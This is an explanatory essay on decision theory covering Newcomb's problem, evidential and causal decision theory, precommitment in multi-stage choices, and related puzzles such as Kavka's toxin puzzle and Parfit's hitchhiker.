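# Precommitment in Newcomb-type problems: when no sequence of individually rational choices reaches the best outcome

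## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and choices made in sequence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what the outcome will be. Newcomb's problem is one of its standard test cases. A predictor forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast before she chooses, so her choice is evidence about her situation but cannot change it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

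Most of the debate concerns a single choice, but a different problem arises when an agent chooses more than once. Each of her choices may be rational according to a decision theory, yet the whole sequence may be worse, by the theory's own standard, than another she could have followed. In some cases, no complete sequence is rational according to the theory. She could often avoid these problems if she could precommit, that is, fix a later choice in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether the fault lies in the theory, in the agent's inability to precommit, or in the practice of judging acts one at a time.

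### The two boxes

Two boxes stand in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined you and forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nobody can now alter the contents. She has been right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

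| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We assume that you care only about the money, value each extra dollar as much as the last, and will play once.

The two main theories both tell you to maximise expected utility, which is an average of the possible payoffs weighted by probability. They disagree about the weights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state of the world S by its probability given that you perform the act A:

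V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here u(A & S) is the worth of doing A when S holds, and the sum runs over all the states. V measures how good you would expect things to be on learning that you had done A. With a 99% predictor:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box by a wide margin. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that, with these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

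Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it can be expected to bring about, and your act brings about nothing inside the opaque box. CDT therefore weights the states by their plain probability, with no condition on the act:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A & S)

Let p be your probability that the predictor foresaw one box. Then one-boxing has a value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has a value of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is, because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Two-boxing therefore causally dominates one-boxing, meaning that it gives a better result in every state that the choice cannot affect.

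CDT's dominance argument requires states that your act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* redraws the table with columns for "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, and neither row is better in both columns, so the dominance argument seems to fail. But once the predictor has made her forecast, your act determines whether it was right, so these columns are not the kind of states CDT requires.

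The usual argument for ignoring good evidence about a million dollars is a medical case, the smoking lesion. In this case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. Smoking is then evidence that you have the lesion, but giving it up does nothing for your health. EDT in its simple form still recommends abstaining, which many people think mistakes a symptom for a cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that statisticians know this pattern as confounding. EDT compares people who smoke with people who do not, whereas CDT compares what would happen if an outside intervention determined whether people smoked. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, gives a more direct argument about the boxes themselves. If you were playing on behalf of an orphan who could see inside them, he would beg you to take the option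 that CDT recommends, whatever he saw.

EDT's calculation also requires the 99% to be your own probability given everything you know about yourself. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy graduate student faces the boxes. The predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

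The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that rational agents are generally in something like her position, since their beliefs and desires produce both the choice and the prediction, and they already know what they believe and desire. The standard reply is that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and a theory of choice has to advise them too.

Neal argues that only a predictor who simulated your thoughts could be almost perfectly accurate, and that you could not then tell whether you were the person or the simulation. Your choice might then cause the million to be there, so CDT recommends taking only one box. On the ordinary reading, you know you are the person in front of the boxes, and CDT recommends taking both, however accurate the predictor is.

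### When no option looks best once chosen

CDT still recommends taking both boxes when you suppose that you will take both. On that supposition, you give the million a 1% chance, so by CDT's formula one box is worth $10,000 and two are worth $11,000. An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best by CDT's standard on the supposition that you will choose it. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because if you suppose that you will one-box, p rises to 0.99, and one box is then worth $990,000 while two are worth $991,000.

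In a different problem, you must take exactly one of two opaque boxes, Left and Right. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in whichever box she expected you to leave. If you settle on Left, she probably foresaw that, so the money is probably in Right. CDT's formula then gives Left an expected value of $10 and Right $90, so you switch to Right, but the same reasoning now favors Left. Neither option is ratifiable. This is *decision instability*, which Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines as a situation in which every available act, supposing that you perform it, has a lower expected utility than some other act.

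EDT has no such difficulty. Each box is worth $10 given that you take it, so EDT ranks them equally. Tossing a coin is one way to resolve the difficulty for CDT. If you can toss one and the predictor cannot foresee how it lands, each box is worth $50 and CDT ranks no option above tossing. Without a coin, there is no agreed answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce hold that deliberation in such cases should end with a probability for each option, while Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that it should end with an option.

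Reversing the predictor's policy creates the opposite problem. If she puts the $100 in the box she expected you to take, both options are ratifiable. CDT then endorses whichever one you were already leaning towards, so your choice depends on your initial beliefs.

### Choosing more than once

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves your concerns badly although each choice in it seems to serve them well. Such problems do not need a predictor. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Here is her evening as a decision tree, with illustrative numbers for how much she values each ending as she sets out:

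```
At home --+-- stay in ............................  6
          |
          +-- go to the bar --+-- order soda .....  10
                              |
                              +-- order a drink ..  0
```

Suppose also that once she is at the bar she will want the drink more than the soda.

A *plan* specifies one act for each choice she will face. Her three plans are to stay in, to go and order soda, and to go and order a drink. As she now sees it, the second is the best. A *myopic* chooser picks the best plan and takes its first step without asking whether she will take the next one. She goes to the bar, drinks, and ends with 0. A *sophisticated* chooser starts from the last choice and reasons backwards. She sees that she would order the drink at the bar and end with 0, so she stays in and gets 6. Most writers regard sophisticated choice as more reasonable, but it does not get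 her the 10 she would get by going and ordering soda.

*Binding* herself to a plan would help the agent, but Meacham distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, the agent has an extra option at the start that leads straight to the plan's outcome, with no further choices to make. The woman might, for example, give her money to a friend with firm instructions about soda. In the second, the agent has no extra option but has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. The first meaning is the one that matters for judging decision theories, because willpower does nothing for an agent who follows a theory at every step. She would carry out any plan that agrees with the theory's advice at each point anyway, and to carry out any other plan she would have to stop following the theory.

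In the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz uses two terms that help describe the gap between 10 and 6. A plan is *choosable* if it would be a rational choice for an agent who could pick a whole plan at once, certain that she would follow it. It is *implementable* if each of its acts is a rational choice when its turn comes. Going out for soda is choosable but not implementable, while staying in is implementable but not choosable. An agent is dynamically consistent when the choosable plans are the same as the implementable ones.

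The woman's preferences change on the way to the bar, so nobody blames decision theory for how her evening turns out. Schwarz sets out conditions under which one would expect the two sets to coincide: the agent's basic desires stay the same, she updates her beliefs on evidence by the ordinary rule, and she knows that she will choose rationally at every point. In some Newcomb-type problems with several stages, all these conditions hold and the two sets still differ. It is odd that it should matter whether she makes two choices together or one after the other when her desires stay the same and she learns nothing important in between.

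Causalists often answer by appealing to control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a view on which the principle of maximising utility applies only to options that an agent can adopt immediately and at will. She cannot adopt a sequence that way, because she has to make each choice at its own time, so a sequence is rational if the choices in it are. Schwarz likewise treats the agent's later acts as if they were somebody else's. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone, and neither is irrational for failing to. Much of the dispute over multi-stage cases is about how far this comparison holds for a single person with one set of aims.

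### Three meanings of "the best outcome"

Sjölander complains that authors in this field often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He measures performance by how a population would fare if someone imposed a given decision theory on it. Arguments about precommitment are open to the same complaint, because "the best outcome" can mean at least three things, which differ even in the original problem.

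"The best outcome" can mean the largest payoff in the table. In Newcomb's problem that is $1,001,000, which goes to someone who takes both boxes after the predictor predicted they would take only one. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this happens to one in a hundred people who take both boxes, and no plan secures it reliably.

The best outcome can also mean the result of the plan with the highest expected value *before the prediction*, when the plan can still affect what the predictor does. That plan is to take one box, which has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. CDT agrees with EDT here if the agent can bind herself early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that a CDT agent would eagerly bind herself to taking one box before the prediction, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box.

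It can also mean the result of the plan that does best *with the prediction held fixed*. We then compare plans within each column of the table, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each. This standard does not always pick out a single plan. In the Left and Right problem, for example, the better box depends on what the predictor foresaw. But the standard can still rule out a plan that does worse than another in every column.

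A two-boxer who gets $1,000 has missed the best outcome in the second sense but achieved it in the third. A causalist can therefore accept the observation behind the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, that two-boxers predictably end up poorer, and still deny that any of them chose badly.

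## Newcomb's problem with an offer to commit

Suppose you learn on Sunday that you will face the two boxes on Wednesday. The predictor will examine you on Tuesday, and that evening it will either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. A firm sells a device that makes you take only the opaque box on Wednesday, whatever you think by then. How much a follower of CDT should pay for the device depends almost entirely on which day the firm offers it.

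### An offer before the prediction

Say the firm calls on Monday. If you buy the device, the predictor will examine someone who is going to take one box, so you can expect the one-boxer's $990,000, less the fee. If you decline, you will arrive on Wednesday free to choose, and CDT will recommend both boxes. You know this about yourself already, and the predictor will probably find it out, so you can expect only $11,000. The difference, $979,000, is the most that a CDT agent would pay. (This assumes that the predictor is no better with people who own the device than with anyone else. If she never erred about them, the limit would be $989,000.)

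Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one box if you can do so before the prediction. The figures below show the whole problem with a fee of $100,000, averaged over the predictor's right and wrong forecasts.

```
Monday          Tuesday       Wednesday

--+-- buy ..... forecast .... device takes one box ...  $890,000
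  |
  +-- decline . forecast --+-- take one box ..........  $990,000
                           |
                           +-- take both boxes .......   $11,000
```

The best plan is to take one box without paying for the device, as the predictor will foresee. But CDT never recommends the final step of taking one box, because by Wednesday two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing. A CDT agent can therefore choose this plan on Monday but cannot carry it out. A myopic chooser starts on the plan, changes her mind on Wednesday and averages $11,000. A sophisticated chooser foresees that change of mind and pays $100,000 for the device.

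An EDT agent declines the device, takes one box and averages $990,000. She has this advantage only because the box is opaque. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that with transparent boxes, both EDT and CDT agents would want to bind themselves.

The CDT agent does not lose by buying the commitment, since declining the offer would have left her with $11,000. But the purchase is odd, because it protects her from a judgement that she expects to make soberly, on good evidence, and that she already thinks will be correct. The woman who gives her money to a friend before going to the bar, by contrast, is guarding against a craving.

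The device also does not make one-boxing a rational decision. On Schwarz's account, it turns your Wednesday self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. He therefore thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box but could not rationally decide to. Greene (2013) adds in *Rationality and Success* that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with different acts available. CDT does well in that problem, but that is no defence of its advice to people who never get an offer.

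Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, sets the deadline for committing at the moment when the predictor has gained the information she will use. An offer on Tuesday evening, after the examination but before she fills the box, therefore comes too late. Burgess accepts both parts of the causalist's advice, which are to commit to one box while still in the first stage and to regard two-boxing as the rational option. Neal builds the second stage into the problem by giving the participant ample time to think after the boxes are ready. Without that time, the participant's deliberation might influence the prediction, and CDT and EDT might no longer disagree.

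The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn doubts that the second stage contains a decision. Neal reports his view as being that thinking the matter over on Wednesday only reveals an opinion that was latent in you before the examination, so your only decision came early enough to affect the box. Neal replies that people sometimes reconsider an opinion and reach a different one, which is hard to explain if they were only uncovering what they already thought.

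### An offer after the prediction

If the firm calls on Wednesday morning, nothing a CDT agent buys can affect what the predictor did. The device would only stop her from taking the extra $1,000, so she would want at least $1,000 to accept it. Its value to her has fallen from $979,000 to minus $1,000 in two days, though she still wants only money and has learned nothing about what is in the box.

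Yudkowsky and Soares use a pair of such offers to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion. Suppose a CDT agent is offered one device that binds her to take one box, effective before the prediction, and another that binds her not to smoke, effective before any cancer spreads. She will accept the first and refuse the second. This contrast is real, and it does not depend on timing. Even a binding that took effect before the lesion appeared would not help her, because lesions do not form in response to what people are going to do. But a causalist can explain the contrast in causal terms, since the first device is a cause of the prediction and the second is not a cause of the lesion. It therefore implies nothing about a choice made after the prediction, which causes neither the prediction nor the lesion.

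Meacham describes a version in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born, so any offer to commit comes too late to affect it. Even an agent who can bind herself to anything she likes will still take both boxes if she follows CDT, and will most probably get $1,000. So the inability to commit does not fully explain why two-boxers do poorly.

Meacham's version also separates two objections to CDT that are easy to confuse. CDT never favours a plan of taking one box at any point in this agent's life. If she chose a whole plan, she would choose the one she actually carries out, and her view of it never changes. The objection that Monday's advice conflicted with Wednesday's in the first case therefore doesn't apply here, but the objection that CDT agents end up with less money still does.

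### A predictor who penalises commitment

In the first case, the CDT agent could at least get the million by buying the device. The following variant, constructed as an illustration, removes that option. The firm gives the device away on Monday. On Tuesday the predictor checks who has it and leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who does. She treats everyone else as usual.

| Monday | Wednesday | Expected result |
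|---|---|---|
| Accept the device | Device takes one box | $0 |
| Decline | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Decline | Take both boxes | $11,000 |

We can again reason backwards. On Wednesday, CDT recommends taking both boxes to anyone who is free to choose. On Monday, the comparison is therefore between $0 and $11,000, and CDT recommends declining. CDT recommends each step, but together the steps miss the million unless the predictor makes one of her rare mistakes. Earlier, the CDT agent fell short of the free course only by the size of the fee. Now there is nothing for her to buy, and she falls short by $979,000.

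The order of events hardly matters. Suppose the predictor had forecast both choices before Monday, filling the box only if she expected you to decline the device and then take one box. The device would not affect the contents, and a CDT agent would decline it because using it would cost $1,000 on Wednesday.

You could also commit yourself without the device, by signing a contract on Monday to pay a friend $2,000 if you take both boxes. On Wednesday, taking the second box would lose you $1,000 overall, so CDT would recommend leaving it. To rule out every way of committing, the predictor must also leave the opaque box empty for people with contracts like this.

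A causalist may object that the problem is rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure, and as fair if it responds only to predictions about what they will do. By that test this problem is fair, because the predictor responds to two acts, accepting a device and taking a box, and not to the reasoning behind them. The problem is very artificial, and nobody should expect to meet it, but it shows that "commit early" is good advice for only some Newcomb problems.

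### Not knowing whether the prediction has been made

All these offers came on a known side of the prediction. Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, removes that knowledge. The boxes hold what they usually hold, but Predictor works in one of two ways, each about half of the time. Either he has already forecast your choice and filled the opaque box or left it empty accordingly, or he is waiting to see what you take and will put the million in afterwards if you take only the opaque box. There is also a Metapredictor, with an excellent record of foreseeing both your choices and Predictor's. She tells you that one of two things is true:

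- you will take both boxes, and Predictor will make his move after you choose;
- you will take only the opaque box, and Predictor has already made his move.

If you expect to take both boxes, Predictor is still waiting, so your choice will determine whether the million goes in, and you should take one box. If you expect to take one box, he has already moved and the contents are fixed, so you should take both. This is a case of decision instability, because each provisional decision gives you a reason to abandon it. Your choice is evidence about whether Predictor moves early or late, but it doesn't cause him to do either. What your choice will cause depends on when he moves, and so does CDT's recommendation.

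A little arithmetic shows how delicate the instability is. Let w be your probability that Predictor is still waiting. If he is waiting, taking one box gets you $1,000,000 rather than $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If he has already moved, it costs you $1,000. So:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = $999,000 × w − $1,000 × (1 − w) = $1,000,000 × w − $1,000

CDT therefore recommends one box whenever w is above one in a thousand. If you take the Metapredictor's statement as certain, w falls to zero once you suppose you will take one box, and the loop runs as Bostrom describes. If you instead allow a 1% chance that Predictor is still waiting when you take one box, one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by $9,000, so it is ratifiable and the loop stops. The case is a problem for CDT only if you are more than 99.9% confident in the Metapredictor's statement.

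With complete trust, w is your probability of taking both boxes. Causalists who think that deliberation can end in a probability for each option will then say that it ends at a 99.9% probability of taking one box, where CDT is indifferent. EDT recommends taking one box, because that means a very likely million, while taking both means a certain $1,000.

Early commitment would help a CDT agent here too. If she had bound herself to taking one box before either forecast, Predictor would have put in the million whether he foresaw her choice or watched it, apart from his occasional errors. Once she is in front of the boxes, she cannot use the causalist's usual advice (take one box if you can still affect the contents, both if you cannot), because she cannot tell which case she is in until she has decided what she will do.

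### The causalist's defence: control comes and goes

When the dates are known, causalists can easily explain why the advice changes. On Monday you can affect what goes into the box, and on Wednesday you cannot, so a rule of bringing about the best results you can will favour committing on Monday but not on Wednesday. Similarly, a passenger is not inconsistent if she will pay for a ticket before the train leaves but not after. James Joyce defends two-boxing in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) report in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that he answers the complaint that CDT agents end up poorer by saying that CDT makes the best of the situation, with the contents of the box held fixed.

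Unlike a passenger who buys a train ticket at noon and doesn't expect to think at one o'clock that boarding would be a mistake, the CDT agent who buys the device expects to disapprove, on Wednesday, of the act she is paying for. Greene describes the same shift. Before the prediction, an agent has most reason to hope that she will leave the $1,000, and afterward she has most reason to hope that she will take it, although neither her basic desires nor her information about what the act would lead to has changed.

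The defence has to explain why you could not simply decide on Monday to take one box, and save the fee. It relies on Schwarz's point that you control only your present choice, so on Monday you can buy a device but cannot perform Wednesday's act. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that a CDT agent treats her own later choices like any other uncertain event in her surroundings. Taking one box without paying the fee was therefore never one of her options on Monday, and she cannot be blamed for missing it.

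This would be easy to accept if something outside the agent stood in her way, but the only obstacle to the free course is her own decision on Wednesday, which she will make because she follows CDT. Someone with the same boxes and predictor but a different rule of choice could rely on herself and pay nothing. The causalist will answer that this other person throws away $1,000 on Wednesday, which is true if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed. It remains disputed whether an agent may treat a future choice as one of her circumstances when she will make that choice only because of the theory she is using to deliberate.

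Evidentialists cannot easily dismiss the defence, because they need a similar one. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed's view that an agent who is about to receive information faces a different problem from the one she faces once she has it, so EDT may properly advise different acts before and after.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument against two-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, and it doesn't depend on time. If a hundred people choose one box, a hundred choose both, and the predictor is right about ninety-nine in each group, the one-boxers receive $99,000,000 in total and the two-boxers $1,100,000. Both sides in the debate expect this result. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defend CDT, raise the challenge themselves: if you're so smart, why ain't you rich? Meacham regards the difference in wealth as at least a first reason to prefer EDT.

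Gibbard and Harper reply that the predictor rewards people she expects to be irrational, so irrational people do well. David Lewis gave the same answer. Meacham finds the reply consistent but not very satisfying. CDT classes the acts it recommends as rational and the others as irrational. That will not persuade an evidentialist, who holds that if a predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, the act is the rational one.

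Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the reply would work against some theories. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make people who follow this rule rich, but that would be no reason to adopt it, since everybody already knows that it gives terrible advice elsewhere. Whether one-boxing is irrational, however, is the point in dispute, so a causalist who assumes that it is irrational begs the question.

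Greene objects that the reply also misdescribes what the predictor does. The predictor forecasts what an agent will do, regardless of the reasons behind it. If a CDT agent would suffer badly from guilt after taking the second box, leaving it is rational by CDT's own standard, and the predictor rewards her. But if the same agent is likely to take both boxes in a moment of irrationality, the predictor will probably leave her box empty. Greene rejects, on similar grounds, the suggestion that two-boxers suffer for their inability to bind themselves. In some versions of the story, a person with enough charm could persuade the predictor, but it would be strange to conclude that everyone else suffers for a lack of charm.

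These objections refute the slogan about rewarding irrationality, but the causalist has a better answer, which is to compare people who faced the same boxes. Of the two hundred people, a hundred found a full box. Ninety-nine of them were one-boxers, who got $1,000,000 each, and one was a two-boxer, who got $1,001,000. The other hundred found an empty box. Ninety-nine of them were two-boxers, who got $1,000 each, and one was a one-boxer, who got nothing. In both groups, two-boxers did better. One-boxers are richer overall because nearly all of them found a full box.

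Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the argument from riches in terms of envy. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, he makes it a principle of rationality that you never end up envying someone else's mere choices. Rachel, who took both boxes, envies Irene, who took one, and on his account she envies only Irene's choice. A causalist will say that she envies Irene's full box, since Rachel would have gone home with nothing if she had made Irene's choice in front of her own empty box. Yudkowsky would reply that Irene's box was full because of the sort of choice she was going to make, and the two sides would again disagree about what to hold fixed.

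One might fall back on the claim that it is better to be the sort of person who takes one box. Schwarz reports that Spohn recommends binding oneself in advance for this reason, even if one has no idea that a Newcomb problem is coming. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The two boxes look the same as in Newcomb's original problem, but a demon has put the million in the opaque one only if she found that you would take *both* boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000.

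If neither the predictor nor the demon ever errs, being a one-boxer gains you $999,000 each time you meet the original problem and costs you $1,000,000 each time you meet the Revenge, so you come out ahead only if you are at least slightly more likely to meet the original. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that people often offer trust to those they expect to honour it, which is much like Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people in such situations care about integrity, reputation and each other as well as money, so the resemblance may be weaker than it looks.

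The Revenge counts against the claim that one-boxers do better in general. It has less force against the original argument, because the demon pays people for what they would do in some other problem, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them for what they do in the problem they actually face. Oesterheld and Conitzer draw the more modest conclusion that we cannot ask a theory to make its followers the richest in every situation, since for any theory someone could design a problem that rewards agents simply for following a different one. They would find it more damaging if a CDT agent chose to lose money when she could have walked away with no loss, which never happens in the standard problem.

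### Is this ordinary time inconsistency?

Some economists think that philosophers have made too much of all this. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to act. The classic example comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977. In a simple version, a central bank wants low inflation but would also like to raise employment, which it can do only by creating more inflation than the public expected. The public forms its expectations first. In 1982 Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter argued that the bank's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, and John Broome later compared the two.

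| Newcomb's problem | The central bank | Rank for the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, after a forecast of one | High inflation, when the public expected low | Best |
| One box, after a forecast of one | Low inflation, when the public expected low | Second |
| Both boxes, after a forecast of two | High inflation, when the public expected high | Third |
| One box, after a forecast of two | Low inflation, when the public expected high | Worst |

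Whatever the public expects, the bank does better by inflating. The public knows this, so it expects high inflation, and everyone ends up in the third row. If the bank could bind itself beforehand to a rule of low inflation, it would reach the second row. On this view of Newcomb's problem, you should commit to one box if you can do so in advance, but take both at the moment of choice. Ordinary expected-utility theory gives both answers, so neither requires a new decision theory.

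This account of the Monday offer is right and useful. It also identifies the relevant kind of time inconsistency. The term can describe people whose tastes change, like the drinker at the bar, but the bank's aims stay the same throughout. The bank wants to commit because other people act on a forecast of what it will do, and the CDT agent wants to commit for the same reason.

But the economist sides with the causalist without arguing for it. To work out what the bank will do, the economist holds the public's expectations fixed and compares the policies, which is how CDT reasons. An evidentialist who faces the opaque box finds no inconsistency to explain, because she favours one box on both Monday and Wednesday. She would point out that Newcomb's predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box, so anyone who departs from the causalist's advice can expect the predictor to have foreseen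 it. The bank's case requires only that the public foresee the policy the bank will in fact adopt. If the bank held back instead, the model would not require the public to have foreseen it.

The comparison also fits some versions of the problem better than others. When the predictor acts before the agent is born, the agent had no earlier, different preference, so there is no time inconsistency, but two-boxers still end up poor. In Bostrom's case, the agent cannot follow the rule "first commit, then take both" because she does not know which stage she has reached. Economists usually respond to time inconsistency by changing institutions, for example by giving the central bank a binding rule or an independent governor, but the penalising predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who tries the equivalent.

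## The toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker: rewards for an intention

Newcomb's predictor rewards you for an act she expects. In the toxin puzzle and Parfit's hitchhiker, someone rewards you for an intention or a sincere promise, and by the time you act, you have already received or missed the reward.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes the first case. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention then. If you pass, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and you may keep it even if you then decide not to drink.

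Kavka puts no price on the illness, though he assumes that you would gladly bear it for a million. If it is as bad for you as losing $10,000, the payoffs are these:

| | You intended to drink at midnight | You did not |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| You leave the vial | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Leaving the vial is $10,000 better in each column, and by the afternoon you cannot affect which column you are in. CDT therefore recommends leaving it, just as it recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

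### Why the intention does not form

You can't collect the million by planning to skip the drink, because someone who expects at midnight to leave the vial does not intend to drink it. A million dollars would be worth a day's illness, but that gives you no reason to drink, since the money will be there or not whatever you do in the afternoon. Nor can you intend tonight to drink while planning to change your mind tomorrow. Kavka remarks that you would then, at most, be intending to intend.

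The billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives to drink, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. Without the ban on incentives, you could bind yourself by promising to drink to someone who would never release you, by signing over everything you own to your least favourite political party if you fail, or by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. On the figures above, a CDT agent would pay up to $990,000 for such an arrangement before midnight. A promise to yourself would help only if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one.

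The argument that you cannot get the money runs as follows:

1. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking will gain you nothing and cost you a day's illness.
2. You will see this and act rationally, so you will not drink.
3. You know all this tonight.
4. You cannot intend to do something that you are sure you will not do.

CDT can arguably be applied to the intention itself, since the intention would cause the billionaire to pay. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's options are the decisions she can make at that moment, so the effects of deciding count as well as those of the act. On that view, deciding to drink is easily the best thing to do at midnight, if you can do it. But Hedden also requires that you be able to take an option and believe that you can, and both are in doubt here. A CDT agent may be willing to form the intention, but she can't, because she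 knows that CDT will recommend not drinking tomorrow.

EDT does no better, because an EDT agent has seen her bank balance by the afternoon. Drinking would tell her nothing more about the money, so she doesn't drink. If the bank hid the balance until the evening, she might treat drinking as evidence that she had intended to drink. If she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, she would then drink if doing so raised her probability of having the million by more than one percentage point. She could foresee this and so form the intention at midnight. Kavka rules out the obvious source of such evidence by making her the first person to receive the offer or, in an alternative version, by stipulating that past winners drank less often than past losers.

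The puzzle still arises with an imperfect scanner. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 70% to 80%, both for people who tell the truth about their intentions and for people who lie about them. Someone who really intended to drink the toxin would then have a 70% to 80% chance of the million, compared with 20% to 30% for someone who falsely claimed to intend it, so the intention would be worth $400,000 to $600,000 in expected winnings.

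### Parfit's hitchhiker

The second case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You are stranded in a desert at night, and the only other driver for miles stops. You have no money with you, but you offer to pay her once she has driven you home. She can tell whether you mean it, and she will take you only if you are going to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is $1,000 and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

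```
Desert --+-- she expects no payment ... left behind .... -$1,000,000
         |
         +-- she expects payment --- town --+-- pay ....     -$1,000

|

+-- refuse ..         $0
```

Once you are in town, paying loses you $1,000 and refusing loses you nothing. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, so CDT recommends refusing. We assume again that you care only about your own payoffs, and that the driver can neither sue you nor damage your reputation. While still in the desert, you know you will refuse, so you cannot sincerely say you will pay, and the driver leaves without you.

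In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent got her million because she could not see into the box. In Parfit's hitchhiker, she already knows she is in town when she decides whether to pay. The probability that the driver rescued her is then 1 whether she pays or not, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. She would therefore refuse too, and the driver, who predicts this, leaves her in the desert.

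Before the driver decides, both agents would like to be people who pay. If the driver predicts each kind of person correctly 99% of the time, the plan to pay in town has an expected value of −$10,990, and the plan to refuse has one of −$990,000. Either agent would spend up to $979,010 on a device that made her pay. The plan to pay is therefore choosable but not implementable for both agents.

Greene calls this an open Newcomb problem, because it has the structure of Newcomb's problem with the million-dollar box already open. He argues that an agent is "transparent" if others can reliably predict what she will do, and that writers on such cases have been wrong to define transparency by what others can see of her beliefs, dispositions or intentions. In the hitchhiker case, if the driver could read only your present intention, you would do best to intend to pay at first and then change your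 mind on the way. But if she predicts whether you will actually pay, a foreseeable change of mind loses you the lift.

The billionaire rewards only the intention, but that does little to help someone who can foresee whether she will drink the toxin. In the abstract of *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess points out an important similarity between the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. On the causalist's view, you have reason in both cases to be someone who intends a certain act, but no reason to perform it.

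### Kavka: you can intend only what you have reason to do

Kavka accepts that you cannot win the million without tricks, or at least that you would find it extremely difficult. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than a command you could simply give yourself at midnight. Those reasons are features or consequences of the act that you value, and the million is a reason for intending to drink but not for drinking. You cannot form an intention just because you would be rewarded for having it, any more than you can form a belief for that reason.

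He adds that this holds "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". If the vial held water, you could presumably intend to drink it for no reason and collect your money. The puzzle therefore arises only if drinking the toxin has a real disadvantage, just as the hitchhiker's promise is a problem only if keeping it has one.

On Kavka's account, the self-interested hitchhiker cannot sincerely promise to pay. This explains why she stays in the desert but gives her no way to get rescued. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reports that many philosophers expect the toxin puzzle to reveal limits on forming intentions by deliberation, but that they disagree about what the limits are and whether they are metaphysical or rational. Losing the million is no evidence against CDT if nobody who saw the situation clearly could form the intention, since no such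 person could have won it. But if only people who accept CDT's verdict about tomorrow are unable to form the intention, then CDT is part of what stops them from winning.

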